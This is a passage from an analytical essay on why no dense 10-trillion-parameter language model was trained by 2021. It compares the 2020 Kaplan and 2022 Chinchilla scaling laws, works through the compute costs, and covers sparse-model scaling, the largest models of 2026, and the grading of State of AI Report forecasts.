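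Judging by the date and the size, BaGuaLu is probably why Metaculus resolved its 100-trillion-parameter question "Yes" in late March 2022, days before the team presented the system at the conference. If so, the resolution was based on the 174 trillion parameters that the system could handle, since the 14.5-trillion model was far too small. Barnett's question was whether such a model would "be trained", so Metaculus would have made the same generous reading as Hogarth and Benaich.

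The 203 forecasters on that question had put the chance at 90%. On the later question, which covered only dense models, the forecast was 15% in late 2025.

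## How the Chinchilla result changed the expected size of models

In 2020, the best evidence favored using extra compute mostly to train bigger models. The Google-owned laboratory DeepMind overturned that view in March 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The result helps explain why dense models grew more slowly afterward, but it came five months after the forecast's deadline, so it can't explain why nobody had trained a dense 10-trillion-parameter model by October 2021.

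### The 2020 rule

The earlier advice came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the error fell smoothly as they increased model size, data or compute. To get the lowest error from a fixed amount of compute *C*, they concluded, a developer should choose

model size ∝ C^0.73 and training data ∝ C^0.27

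where ∝ means "in proportion to". Ten times more compute calls for a model about 5.5 times larger but only about 1.8 times more data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

Developers followed the first half of this advice more closely than the second. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, listed the largest dense models of the time. Most had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

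| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Microsoft and NVIDIA trained Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion tokens, whereas scaling up from GPT-3 by the 2020 rule would have given roughly 450 billion.

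Kaplan and colleagues also gave a reason not to extend their rule to 10 trillion parameters. The rule adds training data so slowly as models grow that, at some size, the predicted error falls below the lowest error possible with that little data. They expected their laws to break down at or before that size, which they estimated at about 1 trillion parameters, with a range from 100 billion to 10 trillion.

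### What DeepMind found

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 44 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the compute-optimal mix, the one with the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest error at each level of compute. The best size and the best amount of data both grew as C^0.50.
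2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so every budget had a best size in between. It grew as C^0.49, and the data as C^0.51.
3. They fitted a formula to the final errors of all these runs, which gave C^0.46 for size and C^0.54 for data.

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where *L* is the error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an ideal model, because nobody can fully predict how a text continues. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Fitting the formula means finding the values of *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β that best match the measured errors.

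Compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget, doubling the model halves the data. The size penalty shrinks and the data penalty grows. The best size is the one at which a slight increase in *N* would lower the first penalty exactly as much as it raises the second. Solving for that point gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. The fitted values were close to equal, and all three methods showed that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times more compute, the model should be about three times larger and trained on about three times more text.

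Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier result partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Engineers lower it gradually during a run, and a model does best if the decline ends roughly when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. Errors measured in the middle of a long run were therefore too high, because the learning rate had not yet come down, and this made short training look worse than it is. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

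Later researchers found another cause, which was that Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the parameters in the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. That table holds about 16 million of the 44 million parameters in DeepMind's smallest model, more than a third, but only 1% of those in the 16-billion-parameter model. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are and barely affects large ones, so the best size appears to grow faster than it really does.

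To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored higher than both Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG on all five tests below, although Megatron-Turing NLG is nearly eight times Chinchilla's size and used about 1.5 times as much compute.

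| Test (% correct) | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | | |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |

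The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also switched to a better optimizer for Chinchilla, which accounts for some of the gain, and had only these two large runs to compare. Still, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on only four, despite being a quarter of the size.

### Ten trillion parameters, recalculated

GPT-3 is a fair starting point for applying the 2020 rule because OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, the amount Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for its compute. A model with 10 trillion parameters is 57 times larger. Under the rule, model size grows 5.5 times for every tenfold increase in compute, so the larger model needs about 236 times GPT-3's compute and four times its data.

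The Chinchilla result is usually boiled down to 20 training tokens per parameter. For 10 trillion parameters, that makes 200 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^13 parameters × 2 × 10^14 tokens = 1.2 × 10^28 FLOPs

| | 2020 rule | 20 tokens per parameter | Estimate in Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.2 trillion | 200 trillion | 216 trillion |
| Compute (FLOPs) | 7.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
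| Multiple of GPT-3's compute | 236 | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Cost at GPT-3's price per FLOP | $1.1–2.4 billion | $175–380 billion | $190–410 billion |

The costs scale up the estimates of $4.6 million and $10 million for GPT-3. They use 2020 prices, and computing has become cheaper since.

Under the Chinchilla result, training a 10-trillion-parameter model well takes about 160 times as much compute as the 2020 rule implied. On Microsoft's 512 GPUs, the 26-year run would take 17,000 years. The compute that the 2020 rule assigns to 10 trillion parameters would be better spent on a model with about 785 billion, trained on nearly 16 trillion tokens.

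But even developers who valued size above all could not have trained the model in 2021. Under the 2020 rule, training it would have taken about 86 times the compute used for Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model trained by the deadline.

The Chinchilla figure is an extrapolation to more than 20,000 times the compute of Gopher or Chinchilla, the two large runs with which DeepMind tested its rule. The three methods give increasingly different estimates over that range. The third put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, and extrapolating from there with that method's exponent gives about 10^29 FLOPs for 10 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best size grows more slowly at high compute, which would raise the requirement further.

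Developers seldom publish the compute behind their largest models, so it's hard to say how close anyone had come to 10^28 FLOPs by 2026. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, an Amazon paper (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), gives figures for a small cluster of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs that imply each one does about 240 teraFLOPs per second of useful work. At that rate, a million of them would need about 19 months to train the 10-trillion-parameter model. The Amazon team was training sparse models, which use the chips less efficiently, so a dense run could be several times faster. Data is also a problem, because the model would need 15 times as many tokens as the roughly 13 trillion OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, its 2023 model.

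### How the rule has held up

Critics have questioned the precision of DeepMind's estimates and the disagreements between its three methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi et al., 2025) also found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper don't match the models' published dimensions. For all 50 models listed, the standard formula gives a different count from the one reported, by up to 15%.

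The discrepancy made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law with three versions of the parameter counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time, at every compute budget. That makes the figure of 1.2 × 10^28 FLOPs more believable than the 10^29 from the original third method. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant across budgets, while adding a fixed amount to each made the ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out embeddings is much like adding a fixed amount, which is consistent with the explanation for why the 2020 rule was so different. These tests check DeepMind's analysis but add no new large training runs.

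The rule minimizes only the computation used to train a model, not the computation used to run it. Running a model takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so the two totals are equal once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it trained on. A developer who expects heavy use therefore does better with a smaller model trained on more tokens than the rule specifies. This is another reason not to build a dense model with 10 trillion parameters, which would use about 57 times as much computation per answer as GPT-3.

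### Scaling laws for sparse models

Much of this arithmetic doesn't apply to sparse models, because their compute depends on active parameters rather than total parameters. Sarkar and colleagues fitted a scaling law to sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For any fixed number of FLOPs, error kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the sparsest in their data, in which 98.5% of parameters are inactive on each token. Under their law, no total size is optimal for a given compute budget.

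Hardware reduces the benefit of making a model very sparse. Very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so a cluster completes less training in the same number of days. In one example, with four machines running for five days, the best model was somewhat less sparse than the limit.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that models can be too sparse as well as too dense, and that about seven active experts is best. However, its models had at most 9 billion parameters, while Sarkar and colleagues checked their predictions on models with up to 250 billion, so the result from Sarkar and colleagues is probably the better guide to large models. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that performance on reasoning tasks neither steadily improves nor steadily worsens as sparsity increases, and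 cites evidence that extra experts improve memorization more than reasoning.

Total parameter count does help predict a model's quality. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), the total alone explained 93% of the variation in sparse models' performance, compared with 64% for the active count alone and 98% for total and sparsity together. Among models with the same total, those that used more of their parameters on each token had lower error. This is compatible with the Amazon result, which came from holding compute fixed and letting the total grow.

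Chinchilla's advice seems to carry over to mixture-of-experts models in modified form. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) recommends increasing data and active parameters together.

For a 10-trillion-parameter model, the difference is enormous. At 98.5% sparsity it would have 150 billion active parameters, fewer than GPT-3. Training it on 13 trillion tokens would take

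6 × 1.5 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs

or a thousandth of what the dense model needs. Nobody has shown that these laws hold at 10 trillion parameters, but compute alone no longer rules out a model of that total size.

### The largest models of 2026

The largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It kept the record that Moonshot set with Kimi K3 in July, according to 刘 (2026), *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, a China News Service report from October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", and its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3. Moonshot improved on K3 by putting much more compute into post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text.

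Kimi K3.1 Pro has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3. If it uses one in twenty of them on each token, as Ling-1T does, it would have about 140 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-3.

Closed laboratories disclose less. An exception is Elon Musk's xAI, which said Grok V9-Medium had 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as its production model at the time, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026).

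The one report of a model at exactly the forecast's size is a rumor. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, repeated a rumor that OpenAI's then unreleased GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it. The article also estimates that Mythos 5 has 8 trillion parameters, but it attributes that model to OpenAI instead of Anthropic, so it is weak evidence for either number. If the rumor is true, GPT-6 is very probably sparse, because a dense model of that size would be so expensive to train and run.

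### From parameters to data and dollars

Soon after Chinchilla, the State of AI Report shifted its focus from parameter count to training data when forecasting language models. In October 2022 it predicted that a leading language model would train on 10 times more data than Chinchilla, "proving data-set scaling vs. parameter scaling". The same edition still used a parameter count in another prediction, that DeepMind would train a 10-billion-parameter model that learns by trial and error from several kinds of data. The report later graded that prediction a miss.

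The State of AI Report counts the data forecast as correct because GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens, against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. That is 9.3 times as much, slightly short of the forecast 10 times, or 14 trillion. The gap is small enough to overlook, since the GPT-4 figure is unofficial and rounded. The second half of the forecast, that the model would prove data matters more than size, is harder to count as correct. One model trained on more data can't prove that, especially when its developer hasn't published its size. As with the 10-trillion-parameter model, the report graded the headline number generously and ignored the rest of the forecast.

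In 2023, the State of AI Report switched to forecasting cost, predicting a $1 billion training run. It graded this forecast more strictly, as a miss, commenting "Not quite yet — let's give it another year." Based on the 2020 scaling law and GPT-3's prices, training a 10-trillion-parameter model in 2021 would have cost at least roughly $1 billion. None of the report's 29 forecasts since then sets a target for a model's size, training data or training cost.
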